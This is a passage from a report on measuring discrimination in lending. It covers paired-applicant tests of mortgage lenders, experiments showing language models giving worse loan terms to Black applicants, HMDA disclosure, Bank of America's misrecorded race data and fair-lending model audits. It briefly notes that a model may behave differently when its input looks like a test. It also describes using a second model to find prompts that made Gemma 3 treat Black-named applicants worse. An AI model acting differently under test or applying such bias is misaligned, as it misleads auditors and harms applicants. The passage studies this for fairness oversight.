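Bhutta and colleagues could not tell how much of the last 2 points of the denial gap came from discrimination and how much from facts missing from the files. A matched test avoids this problem because the researcher invents the applicants and decides everything the lender learns about them. The researcher sends the same lender two people, emails or loan files that show the same finances and differ only in the trait under study, such as race. A hidden difference in savings therefore cannot explain why the lender treats them differently.

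One pair of applicants proves little when the lender is a person, because a loan officer may answer one email and overlook the next by accident. Researchers therefore run many pairs and choose at random which applicant goes first. They then subtract the share of pairs in which the minority applicant did better from the share in which the white applicant did better. Accidental differences should cancel out in this net figure. But if some lenders do favour minority applicants, the net figure will understate how many lenders treat them worse.

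### Emails to loan originators

Mortgage loan originators are licensed salespeople who advise customers and help them apply for loans but do not make the final decision. For *Discrimination in Mortgage Lending* (2016), Hanson, Hawley and colleagues emailed 5,181 of them across the United States in spring 2012. Each originator received two enquiries, a week apart, from fictitious men with names such as Brendan Nelson and Jamal Washington. Some emails mentioned a high credit score, some a low one and some none. The researchers varied the greetings and phrasing so that the second email would not look copied from the first.

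Originators answered 68.3 percent of the emails from white-sounding names and 65.7 percent of those from Black-sounding names. About 3,900 originators received emails from one customer of each race. Half of these answered both, 16.3 percent answered neither, 17.9 percent answered only the white customer and 16.1 percent answered only the Black customer. The difference between the last two groups, 1.8 percentage points, falls just short of conventional statistical significance, although the difference in overall response rates is clearly significant.

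About a third of the originators treated the two customers differently, but most of them probably did so for reasons unrelated to race. The experiment is therefore evidence of discrimination in the market as a whole, but an unanswered email is very weak evidence that a particular originator discriminated. Hanson and colleagues calculate that having a Black-sounding name reduced the chance of a reply as much as having a credit score 71 points lower. Credit scores had only a modest effect on whether originators replied, so this penalty is less severe than the 71-point figure may suggest.

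### Visits to lenders' offices

The Urban Institute, a research organisation, tested lenders in person for the US housing department. *All Other Things Being Equal* (Turner, Freiberg and colleagues, 2002) describes about 250 pairs of visits to lenders in Los Angeles and Chicago. The testers posed as first-time buyers and asked how much they could borrow and which kinds of loan might suit them. The testers in each pair had nearly the same income, debts, savings and minor credit problems, but the minority tester was always slightly better qualified. After each visit, the testers filled in a standard report without discussing the visit with their partners.

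The table gives some of the largest differences. In the remaining pairs, the lender treated both testers alike on that measure.

| Test | Measure | White tester did better | Minority tester did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, Black and white | Heard about more loan products | 48.2% | 21.4% |
| Chicago, Black and white | Received more advice on qualifying | 50.6% | 29.1% |
| Chicago, Black and white | Received more follow-up calls or letters | 12.7% | 1.3% |
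| Chicago, Hispanic and white | Heard a higher maximum loan | 51.9% | 19.2% |
| Los Angeles, Black and white | Received more advice on qualifying | 43.2% | 18.9% |
| Los Angeles, Hispanic and white | Obtained an estimate of the loan amount | 11.4% | 1.3% |

On visits two days apart, a loan officer in one Los Angeles office told a white tester that she could borrow $332,500 and a Black tester with matching finances that she could borrow $237,500. The overall pattern was much the same whether or not the two testers met the same officer, although lenders often attribute such differences to customers seeing different staff.

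A study with so many measures will produce some significant results by chance. Ross, Turner and colleagues (2005), in *Mortgage Lending in Chicago and Los Angeles*, allowed for this by grouping the results into six kinds of treatment. Even if lenders treated everyone equally, at least one of the six would look significant about 26 percent of the time, but three or more would only about 0.2 percent of the time. In Chicago, Black testers fared significantly worse on four and Hispanic testers on three. In Los Angeles, each group had a significant difference on only one, which is consistent with equal treatment overall. The 2002 report had described a significant risk of worse treatment in both cities, but the evidence is much stronger for Chicago.

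The testers never authorised a credit check or submitted an application, so the lenders had nothing to enter in their HMDA registers. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination in approvals, which matched visits cannot measure directly, may matter more than discrimination at this stage. But customers who get no reply, or who hear that they can afford much less than they can, may give up without applying, like the 80 customers the invented bank discouraged.

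The researchers used lenders' 1998 HMDA filings to select lenders for the experiment. They listed those with at least 90 applications in each area and gave lenders with more applications a higher chance of selection. Many lenders had no office that an ordinary customer could visit. Those that did received only 56 percent of reported applications in Los Angeles and 62 percent in Chicago, so the findings may not apply to the rest of the market.

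### Credit records that show little discouragement

Bhutta and colleagues found no consistent sign of discouragement among real borrowers. They used the records that credit checks leave when people shop for a mortgage, and compared the number of people with such checks in mid-2020 with the number of applications in HMDA, by race and credit score. If lenders were turning Black customers away after the credit check, there would be fewer applications per person checked among Black customers than among white customers. But there were slightly more in the lower score bands and about as many in the top band. Hispanic customers had somewhat fewer applications per person checked. Lenders might also have turned people away before any check, but the share of borrowers with a check, just over 20 percent, differed little between racial groups.

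These results may not conflict with the experiments, because the two methods covered different people. The credit records covered only people who already had a mortgage, during a boom in refinancing. The testers in Los Angeles and Chicago posed as first-time buyers with little savings, who depend more on a loan officer's advice. The records also cannot show whether a customer applied for a smaller loan after a discouraging conversation.

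Small differences in treatment may also have little effect on how many people apply. Suppose a customer emails three originators, who each reply independently at the rates Hanson and colleagues found. A white customer would get no reply 3.2 percent of the time and a Black customer 4.0 percent. That difference would be hard to see in market totals, even though the Black customer would on average have fewer offers to compare.

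A government survey of mortgage borrowers suggests that the difference in service continues after people apply. Bhutta and colleagues found that Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to have redone paperwork because of processing delays. HMDA data would show these loans only as approvals.

### Loan applications given to language models

Researchers can run the same experiment on a language model. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, explain why this gives a cleaner result than an experiment on people. If researchers switch off the randomness in a model's output, the same input always produces the same answer. They can then change one word and attribute any change in the answer to that word. A loan officer, by contrast, always receives the second enquiry at a different time and may remember the first.

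*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known mortgage experiment of this kind. The team, based mainly at Lehigh University, took 1,000 real applications from the public HMDA file for 2022. The file has no credit scores, so they assigned scores of 640, 715 and 790. They made six versions of each application, one for each combination of score and race (Black or white), and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. In further experiments, they replaced the stated race with a name or a city, or added an instruction to "use no bias".

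| How the prompt indicated race | Black applicants' approval gap | Extra interest |
|---|---|---|
| Stated directly | 8.5 points | 35 basis points |
| Name associated with Black or white people | 1.3 points | 10 basis points |
| City with a high or low Black population | Not significant | 6 basis points |
| Stated directly, with the instruction to use no bias | About zero | 14 basis points |

When the prompt stated race, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval, and about 30 points higher to get the same interest rate. The gaps were larger for applicants with low scores. An instruction to comply with fair lending laws removed about 70 percent of the approval gap and 30 percent of the rate gap. The instruction to use no bias removed nearly all of the approval gap and about 60 percent of the rate gap. The university's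 press release, *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024), reported that the bias "virtually disappeared" after the no-bias instruction, but that was true only of approvals.

Bowen and colleagues also tested seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All eight recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants than for white ones, but their approval decisions varied widely. Meta's smaller Llama 3 model approved every application, so it had no approval gap. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave usable answers to nearly all the prompts that described a white applicant but only 74 percent of those that described a Black one, a difference that would not appear in a count of approvals and denials.

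The experiment tested the leading models of April 2024, which their developers have since replaced. It also did not reflect actual lending, since Bowen and colleagues did not expect lenders to use an off-the-shelf chatbot for underwriting, and a lender would be unlikely to state an applicant's race in the prompt. The versions with names and cities are more realistic, and their gaps were much smaller.

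### Later models and other cues

Cook and Kazinnik tested five openly available models from July 2024 and also found that applicants with the same finances got different recommendations depending on race. They doubt that an instruction in the prompt is enough to fix this, because it may mask the bias without removing it. When they adjusted the models' internal calculations instead, the average gap in loan terms between Black and white applicants fell by about a third.

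More recently, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved Black and white applicants at the same rate and with the same confidence, and the main findings held for two other open models. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the problem is solved in newer models. The experiment covered approvals but not interest rates, where Bowen and colleagues found the more persistent gap, and it signaled race through names, which had produced only a small approval gap in 2024.

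Tripathy and Buckmann also found that Gemma 3 still carried information about race in its internal calculations. Artificially amplifying that information reversed nearly all of the model's decisions in some conditions. Using a second language model, they found prompts that did not ask for biased decisions but made Gemma treat applicants with Black-sounding names much worse. Artificial changes inside a model do not show that ordinary applicants would be harmed, but the prompt results suggest that a developer may find no gap before release and a deployer may then create one by writing different instructions.

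The result also depends heavily on which cue the tester chooses. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models to rate short texts. When judging whom to hire, the models tended to favour applicants with minority names. But all 19 rated the same sentence as less professional when it was written in the dialect African American Vernacular English than in standard American English. A tester who tried only names and hiring would have concluded that the models favoured minorities. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, tested six models that run on a user's own computer and found that even the preference for one name over another varied greatly with the sentence around it.

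Bias can also arise before the model makes a lending decision. In *MortarBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that process mortgages, researchers added invented deposits to a bank statement and asked which could have come from abroad. Seven models chose deposits from people with English names 15.7 percent of the time, and chose those from people with non-English names an average of 58 percentage points more often. A purpose-built agent reduced the gap to 33 points. If a lender asks for extra proof about deposits from abroad, applicants whose relatives have non-English names could face more delays, and a test that changed only the applicant's own name would miss this.

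House hunters may encounter bias even earlier, when choosing where to live. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) describes a 2024 audit in which GPT-4 engaged in racial steering, directing people towards different neighbourhoods according to race. These recommendations could influence where someone applies for a mortgage, but the lender's register would contain only the address they eventually chose.

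### From a measured gap to actual harm

A matched test measures how strongly a trait affects a decision, but not how many people the effect harms. Suppose a lender's system has the 1.3-point approval gap that Bowen and colleagues found for names. If the lender follows the system's recommendations on 10,000 applications from people with distinctively Black names, it will refuse about 130 more of them than if they had white-sounding names. If the lender removes names before the system reads the applications, this effect disappears. The matched test on the model gives the same result in both cases, so an overseer also needs to know how the lender uses the system and how many people it affects.

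With outcome data, an overseer does not have to guess the cause of a gap in denials in advance, because the gap will appear in the lender's register whether it came from a name, a dialect or a misread bank statement. Experiments with matched applicants can then help show whether race itself caused the gap.

Matched tests work best for finding disparate treatment. They are much less useful for finding disparate impact, because both applicants in a pair have the same credit score, rent history and savings. Software that ignores rent payments, as Fannie Mae's once did, will treat both applicants alike and pass the test. A tester could vary the rent history instead, but would first have to suspect that the software ignores it, and would still need population data to know whom this affects most.

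Matched testing is separate from both development audits and outcome reporting. A developer can run thousands of pairs before release at little cost, and an auditor can repeat them. A regulator or campaign group can also send matched enquiries to a lender's live chatbot, much as Hanson and colleagues emailed loan originators, without access to the underlying model. A live test includes the deployer's instructions and any documents the system consults, which a test of the model alone would leave out. The test should resemble ordinary use as closely as possible, because a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test.

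## How lenders responded to being measured

A lender that must disclose its denials by race to regulators and the public can change how it lends, as Congress hoped. It can also leave race out of its records, stay below the size at which reporting becomes mandatory, or ask the government to require less data. Lenders have done these last three things, or something close to them. It is much harder to tell how much disclosure improved their lending.

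### Whether disclosure changed lending

In 1975 Senator Proxmire told the Senate that HMDA would put pressure on banks through "competition for the saver's dollar", because savers who learned that a local bank was neglecting their area could move their deposits. *National Community Reinvestment Coalition et al v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (Howell, 2022), a federal judge's ruling on HMDA's reporting thresholds, quotes the speech. The ruling's main example of HMDA at work, however, is the Atlanta newspaper series and the Justice Department case that followed, which had nothing to do with savers.

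Atlanta's lenders responded to the series by putting $72 million into special loan pools, equal to about 7 percent of a year's lending in the reports Dedman had analysed. A lasting change is harder to find. The ratio of lending in white areas to lending in Black areas fell from 5.4 in 1986 to 4.2 in Wyly and Holloway's later figures, but it had been 4.0 in 1984, four years before the series appeared.

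The adjusted denial gap fell more impressively, from about 8 points for minority applicants in Boston to 2 points for Black applicants nationally. Bhutta and colleagues credit better compliance with fair lending law, and disclosure may have contributed. But other changes came soon after the public first saw individual application records in 1991. The Justice Department settled with Decatur Federal in 1992, regulators rewrote their tests under the Community Reinvestment Act in 1995, and automated underwriting spread through the industry during the 1990s.

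Automated underwriting could have narrowed the gap even if no lender worried about its published figures. Lenders in Boston had seemed more willing to excuse flaws in white applicants' files. Loan officers can still do that, but they now start from a recommendation that does not depend on their impression of the applicant.

The effects of disclosure are hard to separate from those of enforcement, because regulators use the disclosed data to choose which lenders to examine. A bank that tightened its procedures because it feared an examination was responding to both. If Congress had passed the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) without any law against discrimination, the same data might have had much less effect on lenders.

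Ideally, researchers would compare lenders that had to report with similar lenders that did not. The government created such groups in 2020, when it excused about 1,700 small lenders from reporting, and a court reversed the change two years later. But an excused lender stops filing, so HMDA has no record of its lending during the exemption. The federal National Mortgage Database covers loans from lenders of every size, but it is a 5 percent sample, so a lender that makes 50 loans a year would contribute only two or three.

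The CFPB also lacked a comparison group when it reviewed the expansion of HMDA that took effect mainly in 2018. It found that the requirements had little direct effect on the features of mortgages, and it knew of no evidence that they had driven lenders out of the market or kept new ones out. After January 2018, financial institutions were 0.3 percentage points more likely to make ordinary mortgages and 3 points less likely to open home equity lines of credit, although the total number of those lines did not fall. The agency urged caution with these before-and-after figures because the wider economy also affects lending. They are some evidence that reporting does not shrink the market, but they do not show whether lenders treated minority applicants any better.

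The evidence that lending changes is stronger when disclosure comes with a duty to lend. Under the CRA, regulators consider a bank's record in poorer areas when the bank applies to open a branch or buy another bank, so a bank with a poor record could lose a merger. HMDA has no penalty for bad figures that a lender reports correctly. *Strategically Staying Small* (Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra, 2022) summarises earlier research on the CRA, most of which found that it increased the supply of mortgages or small-business loans. One study found no increase over a short period, and another found only a small one. Researchers disagree about whether the extra loans were riskier.

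### The applicants whom Bank of America did not ask

Lenders must ask mortgage applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex, but applicants may refuse to answer. If an applicant refuses in person, the lender has to fill in the answers from the applicant's appearance or surname, while for a refusal over the phone the lender records that the applicant did not provide the information. Between 2016 and 2020, about 75 percent of Bank of America's applications came by phone, and hundreds of its loan officers recorded refusals for applicants they had never asked.

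The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023), which the bank accepted without admitting or denying the findings, gives the fullest account. The bank had more than 4,500 loan officers and received over 300,000 applications a year. Its policy required officers to read out a script explaining why federal law requires questions about race, ethnicity and sex, and then to read out every category for each. The bank had recorded the calls of officers in its centralised lending operation since 2010, but not the calls of officers based at or near branches, who handled more than half of all applications.

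In early 2013 the bank analysed its branch-based lending and found that officers were recording "information not provided" for about 13 percent of applications, compared with about 10 percent at other large banks. That July it began a monthly report on the rate for each of these officers. The rate for the whole company then moved as follows:

| Period | Monitoring of branch-based officers | Applications recorded as "information not provided" |
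|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | Monthly report begins | 13% |
| Early 2016 | Monthly report continues | 6% |
| About a year later | None, stopped in 2016 | 9% |
| Start of 2020 | None | 17% |
| After the 2020 and 2021 reforms | Monthly report, then recorded calls as well | Close to the early 2016 level |

The bank stopped producing the monthly report in 2016, even though that April's report still showed some offices and several officers with rates three to four times the branch-based average.

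After a single customer complained in 2020, the bank reviewed its records and found 113 loan officers who had reported that every one of their applicants between January and March of that year declined to give race and ethnicity. It later found roughly 290 more who had done the same over a three-month period between 2016 and 2021. An average officer at the bank took about 17 applications a quarter. If each applicant had a 17 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all 17 would refuse would be less than one in a trillion.

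The bank reported the problem to the government, retrained its staff, restarted the monthly report and began to record branch-based officers' calls. Some officers still did not ask the questions. In 2023 the bank told officers to flag the call on which they had asked them, then listened to flagged calls and found some on which the officer had not. That November the CFPB imposed a $12 million penalty. It also ordered the bank to audit a sample of recorded calls, give managers monthly figures for each officer, and review every phone application taken by an officer who exceeded the bank's target rate for three months in a row.

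PYMNTS's *CFPB Fines Bank of America Over Mortgage Lending Data Submissions* reports the bank's response. A spokesperson said that the bank had properly collected the data in 99 percent of applications in the years under review, that its share of applicants not disclosing their race was below the industry average, and that the problem "had no impact on applications". The spokesperson also said that the bank had prompted the inquiry by notifying the government itself.

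The bank's 99 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the rates in the order. If genuine refusals had stayed at 6 percent, about 11 percent of the entries would have been false at the start of 2020. For the bank's figure to be right, most of the increase would have to have come from real refusals, yet the rate fell quickly once the bank was monitoring its officers again. But officers under scrutiny may also have tried harder to persuade reluctant applicants, and the CFPB did not publish a count of false entries.

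Even a 1 percent error rate can matter if the errors are concentrated among denied applicants of one race. The invented bank from the earlier examples denied 100 of its 1,000 white applicants and 36 of its 200 Black applicants. Suppose its officers had recorded 18 of those 36, or 1.5 percent of all the bank's applicants, as declining to state their race. The register would then show 182 Black applicants and 18 denials, a rate of 9.9 percent, and the 8-point gap would vanish.

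If officers left out race at random, the damage would be much smaller. Losing 17 percent of the answers from both groups would leave the expected gap at 8 points and raise its standard error only from 2.9 to 3.2. Bank of America's errors fell between these cases. The CFPB did not find that officers chose which applicants to skip according to race or outcome. But if an officer records no applicant's race, the register cannot show whether that officer treats Black and white customers differently, so the bank's statement that the problem had no impact on applications cannot be checked for those officers.

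The bank's annual filings to the government contained warning signs. The share of applications with no race recorded rose from 2016 to 2020. From the 2018 data onwards, the confidential register also identified the loan officer on each application, so a regulator could have searched for officers who reported that every applicant had declined to give their race. Instead, the inquiry began with a single complaint, even though the main advantage of mandatory reporting is supposed to be that it doesn't depend on complaints.

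The monthly report is also the clearest evidence in this case that measurement changes behaviour. The rate fell when the bank began to track individual officers, rose when it stopped and fell again when it resumed, although the last fall coincided with retraining and call recording. Only the recording of answers improved, and nobody can tell from these figures whether officers also treated applicants more fairly. A deployer whose AI system logs its own decisions would avoid some of these errors. But staff can still falsify a report, as they did at the robotaxi company Cruise after a crash in 2023, and facts such as race have to come from the people affected.

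Demographic data can also be missing for innocent reasons. Since 2018 applicants have been able to name a more specific group, such as Chinese or Filipino, but the CFPB notes that about 34 percent of those recorded as Asian in 2019 had no specific group listed. The missing detail matters because Chinese and Asian Indian borrowers had lower denial rates on average than Hawaiian and Pacific Islander borrowers. Companies and trusts that take out mortgages have no race to report.

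### Staying just below a threshold

A reporting threshold gives firms near it a reason to stay small. To detect this, economists look for bunching, an unusual concentration of firms or transactions just on the favourable side of the threshold. The two best-documented cases in US lending involve thresholds that triggered duties other than HMDA reporting, so they are evidence only by analogy.

*Playing Hide and Seek* (Benzarti, 2019) studies a rule on high-cost home-purchase loans that took effect in January 2014. The rule applied to loans of $50,000 or more whose annual rate exceeded the average rate for borrowers with very good credit by more than 6.5 percentage points, or by more than 8.5 points for smaller loans. Lenders making these loans had to explain the terms and the consequences of default, and borrowers had to see an independent counsellor before approval. The rule also banned some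 terms, such as a large final payment, and capped late fees.

Suppose the average rate for borrowers with very good credit is 5 percent, and a lender would normally charge a riskier customer 12.4 percent on a $100,000 loan. The difference is 7.4 percentage points, so the rule applies. If the lender charges 11.5 percent instead, it avoids the rule but gives up about $900 of interest in the first year.

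Many lenders did something like this. After January 2014, the number of loans above the two lines dropped sharply, and the number at or just below them rose by about as much. Neither the total number of loans near the lines nor their average size fell. Benzarti estimates that rates on the affected loans fell by about 10 percent, or roughly one percentage point. Black borrowers were 2.2 times as likely as others to have such loans, so they gained more than most.

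Benzarti concludes that many of these lenders profited from terms that borrowers did not understand, and gave up interest to keep using them. He thinks paperwork is an unlikely motive, because every lender had to update its systems to check whether a loan crossed the threshold. But a lender that stayed below the threshold still avoided the counselling and disclosures on each loan, so ordinary compliance costs could explain some of the response. Borrowers may also have gained less than the lower rates imply, because lenders could have raised fees to make up for the lost interest, and HMDA did not yet record most fees.

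Banks responded to a size threshold in a more harmful way. From 1995, a bank counted as small under the Community Reinvestment Act (CRA) if it had less than $250 million in assets at the end of either of the two previous years. Small banks had simpler examinations, typically every five years instead of every two, and did not have to disclose where they made their small-business loans. Larger banks also had to pass separate tests of their investments and branch services.

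Cespedes and colleagues found a cluster of banks just below $250 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. There had been none before the reform, and there was none at $150 million or $350 million, where no rule changed. Banks that had between $200 million and $250 million in 1994 grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly after the reform than other banks of similar size. They limited their growth mainly by lending less. Their rejection rates for loans in low- and moderate-income areas rose by 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points relative to other loans, and other banks did not make up the difference. In counties where these banks had more branches, small firms became a slightly smaller share of businesses.

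In this case, avoidance hurt the people the law was meant to help. Disclosure was only one of several duties that took effect at $250 million, so the result does not show that banks will shrink to avoid publishing data. Cespedes and colleagues also could not tell whether banks were avoiding a continuing burden or the one-time cost of new systems. Banks that stayed just below $250 million earned more on their loans, which suggests a continuing burden. But when a second reform in 2005 added a threshold at $1 billion, banks did not cluster below it, which suggests that the setup cost mattered more.

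HMDA's threshold probably creates a weaker incentive to stay below it. Reporting costs a small lender a few thousand dollars a year, so refusing one or two loans to stay under 25 might save money, but giving up dozens would not. A lender must also reach 25 loans in each of the two preceding years, so a single busy year does not require it to report. When the CFPB estimated how many lenders would report at different thresholds, it assumed that they would not adjust their loan volume, and it acknowledged that this was unlikely to be exactly right.

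### Exemptions for small lenders

Lenders that want to report less can also persuade the government to change the rules. Their best argument is that fixed costs make each application more expensive for a small lender to report, while its few records add little to the national data. In 2018 Congress exempted many smaller banks and credit unions from 26 of the 27 fields that the government counted as new. For the simplest lenders, this cut the added cost of the newer rules from about $42 per application to $12.

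GAO examined ten of the affected fields and found that the exemptions left only 3 percent of the newer data missing in 2018 and 2019. In the vast majority of census tracts, at least 91 percent of the data was still available in 2019. The exemptions did not disproportionately affect any racial, ethnic or income group.

The exemptions made the reporting rule harder to enforce. A lender qualifies if it makes few enough ordinary mortgages or opens few enough lines of credit, and regulators count the two separately. But exempt lenders may leave blank the field that shows which type each loan is. GAO suggested that Congress require every lender to fill in this field, so that regulators could check which lenders were entitled to leave the other optional fields blank.

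The CFPB's 2020 rule exempted some lenders from reporting entirely, rather than from only some data fields. It raised the reporting threshold from 25 ordinary mortgages a year to 100. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal DC Court Overturns Closed-End Loan HMDA Reporting Threshold* (2022), this removed data on 112,000 applications from 1,700 lenders, about 1 percent of the 2018 total.

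Five non-profit organisations and the city of Toledo, Ohio, sued. One of the non-profits had used HMDA data to study lending in Rochester and on Long Island, and another tracked redlining in Texas by census tract. Judge Howell accepted that the agency could create exemptions, but struck down the new mortgage threshold because of flaws in its cost-benefit analysis. The judge left in place the higher threshold for lines of credit, which had risen from the planned 100 a year to 200. The CFPB estimates that this increase would reduce the number of institutions reporting these lines from 850 to 594.

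Liu and Rodrigue (2021), in *A Brief Note on General Lending Patterns of Small to Medium Size*, compared lenders that made 25 to 100 loans in 2019 with larger ones. The smaller lenders, mostly community banks and credit unions, were no more likely to lend to Black or Hispanic borrowers. They made a larger share of their loans in rural and poorer areas, but their borrowers had higher incomes and about 30 percent of the loans were for investment properties. Liu and Rodrigue think many of the loans in poorer areas may have gone to outside investors. Leaving these lenders out of the data would hamper research on who buys houses in such areas more than research on racial gaps in home ownership.

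How much a threshold removes depends on whether one counts loans or lenders. The CFPB estimated how many of the 8,466 institutions that made ordinary mortgages in 2020 would have to report at each level:

| Mortgages a year that trigger reporting | Institutions that would report | Share of institutions making mortgages |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5,402 | 63.8% |
| 100 | 3,695 | 43.6% |
| 200 | 2,569 | 30.3% |
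| 500 | 1,308 | 15.5% |

America's Credit Unions has asked for a reporting threshold of at least 500 loans. Even at 500, the institutions that still had to report would make more than 90 percent of the loans. Estimates of the national denial gap would hardly change, but people in a town served mainly by small banks might no longer be able to see who lends there.

The case for relieving small lenders of reporting is fairly strong when the aim is to test one lender for unequal denial rates, because a small lender has too few applicants for a reliable result. The case is weaker when the aim is to detect redlining, because a record of only 80 loans is still useful if none of them were made in the Black half of town. Small lenders' combined records can also reveal a pattern that would not be visible in any one lender's records.

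### The 2026 rule on small-business loans

The Dodd-Frank Act also told the CFPB to collect data on credit for small businesses. The agency issued a broad rule in 2023. Lenders challenged it in three federal courts, and Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* (2026) notes that it never came into effect. On May 1, 2026, the agency replaced it with a narrower one. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* (2026) sets out the differences, of which these are the most important for outcome reporting:

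| | 2023 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Small-business loans a year that trigger reporting | 100 | 1,000 |
| Largest annual revenue of a "small" business | $5 million | $1 million |
| Price of credit | Reported | Removed |
| Reasons for denial | Reported | Removed |
| Race and ethnicity of owners | Detailed groups | Broad groups |
| Farm loans and merchant cash advances | Covered | Excluded |

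The new threshold exempts as many as 1,570 banks and other deposit-taking lenders from reporting. The agency estimates that the rule will still cover 92 to 93 percent of small-business loans made by deposit-taking lenders, compared with 94 to 95 percent under the old threshold. Large institutions make most of these loans, as they do with mortgages.

GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) reports the bureau's estimate that lenders will save $166 million to $181 million a year. The bureau also counted as a benefit that lenders would face less risk to their reputations from public analysis of their data. This helps lenders whose figures the public might misread, as people often misread raw gaps in denials. But disclosure is meant to improve lending partly through fear of bad publicity, so the bureau was counting part of the original purpose as a cost. It acknowledged that less data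 would be available for fair lending enforcement and community development.

The cost argument is strongest for the higher threshold, which exempts small lenders. It is weaker for removing prices and denial reasons, because that also relieves the largest banks, for which extra fields in mortgage reporting have been cheap. But small-business loans vary more than mortgages, so their prices may be harder to collect in a comparable form, and the agency argued that in 2023 it had underestimated this difficulty.

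The CFPB's *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2025), the proposal that led to the 2026 rule, defends starting small by citing HMDA, which began with a few data points from a few lenders and grew over fifty years. The agency hopes simpler requirements will produce better data and says it could expand them later. This history is accurate, but HMDA's slow growth also left the public without data on refusals for about fifteen years and on prices for nearly thirty.

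The small-business data will not include prices, so readers will again be unable to tell expensive loans from other approvals. The data will also omit merchant cash advances, in which a business receives a lump sum in return for a share of its future sales. The agency said that courts had not settled whether these advances count as credit and that it would keep watching the market. Lenders must start collecting data on January 1, 2028, and file it by June 1, 2029, nearly nineteen years after Congress asked for it.

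The 2026 rule also removes the 2023 version's provisions on missing answers. Those provisions treated a low response rate to the questions about race, ethnicity and sex as a possible sign that staff were discouraging applicants from answering, and required lenders to compare their rates with those of similar firms. The agency called the provisions redundant, because lenders must still use procedures "reasonably designed to obtain a response", and said it had no evidence that lenders would fail to comply. It also raised concerns about free speech. Two and a half years earlier, the same agency had ordered Bank of America to track the response rate for each loan officer every month.

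## What audits of the development process catch and miss

Lenders have tested their credit models for discrimination for decades, usually before putting them into use. This testing is the closest thing in lending to a development audit, but lenders and examiners keep it confidential, so outsiders knew little about it. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) gives the first account based on interviews with people who do it. The 35 interviewees were engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators from dozens of organisations, who spoke for up to an hour each about credit models of all kinds.

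Every interviewee at a firm subject to fair lending law described a team responsible for this testing. The law applies to companies that give credit but not to those that only sell credit scores, so the duty falls on the deployer, as it does under HMDA.

### How lenders test their models

Staff usually start by rating each model by how directly it affects customers. Models that approve loans or set prices get the closest review.

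Reviewers then rule out race and other protected characteristics as model inputs, ask whether each remaining input has an understandable connection to creditworthiness, and test whether any is a close stand-in for race. Some lenders keep a green list of inputs anyone may use, a red list of banned inputs and a yellow list of inputs that need more analysis. This review can catch faults that outcome records cannot show, such as the invented bank's sorting of applicants by neighbourhood.

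Reviewers also test the riskiest models for disparate impact. They calculate the adverse impact ratio or a similar measure, and ask whether the gap is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. The interviewees knew of no official threshold, and methods differed. One lender compared the default rates its model predicted for each racial group with the group's past default rates, and considered the model low-risk if it did not widen the gap between groups. A model could pass this test and still refuse far more Black applicants than white ones. Past default rates may also partly reflect past lending, since a borrower whom a broker steered into an expensive loan is more likely to fall behind.

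All of these comparisons need data on race. HMDA requires mortgage lenders to ask applicants their race, and many answer, so the reporting law provides some of the data used to test models. Other lenders mostly estimate race from surnames and addresses, using a method that the CFPB had indicated was acceptable. Black and colleagues note that this gives lenders a reason not to ask customers directly. Lenders have no comparable method for most other characteristics, such as disability. One engineer said firms tested mainly for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

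If a model shows a disparity, many lenders look for a less discriminatory algorithm, meaning one that predicts about as well with a smaller gap between groups. Most interviewees described a method called drop-one analysis, in which staff remove one input, retrain the model, check the gap and then try the next input. One engineer said that this method "doesn't work anymore". It can fail when inputs overlap. Suppose a model uses both the number of an applicant's credit accounts and the age of the oldest one, and each is related to race. If staff remove the first, the retrained model may give more weight to the second, leaving the gap almost unchanged.

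A few lenders searched much harder, building thousands of candidate models and choosing the one with the smallest disparity among those that performed within 1 or 2 percent of the original. An examiner who learned only that two lenders had each "searched for a less discriminatory alternative" would not know that one search was much more likely to succeed.

### Why lenders test and who decides

Interviewees said lenders tested their models for fairness mainly because of examinations. An examiner can ask for a model's test results without waiting for a complaint, whereas the EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints to enforce employment law. One interviewee said their institution looked for fairer models "more to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam" than from fear of lawsuits. Another had not seen regular testing in the insurance industry and thought insurers would do it only if the law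 required it. Regulators use HMDA data to help choose which lenders to examine, so outcome reporting probably also gave mortgage lenders a reason to test their models.

A fair lending team can recommend a fairer model but usually cannot insist on it. Executives may decide that the change would cost too much and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. Some firms refused to give up any accuracy. One vendor described modellers who would not consider replacing a model that scored 0.50 on a standard measure with an alternative that scored 0.49.

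The measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. It is the largest difference, at any cut-off score, between the share of future defaulters who fall below the cut-off and the share of good borrowers who do. Suppose 300 of a lender's 10,000 applicants would default, and the original model's best cut-off excludes 70 percent of them and 20 percent of the good borrowers, which gives 0.50. If the alternative excluded 69 percent of the defaulters and the same share of good borrowers, its statistic would be 0.49, a loss of 2 percent, and the lender would approve three more people who default. The same vendor said that some lenders let a model in use lose 2.5 or 5 percent of its performance before retraining it, and asked why they would not accept a similar loss to reduce a racial gap.

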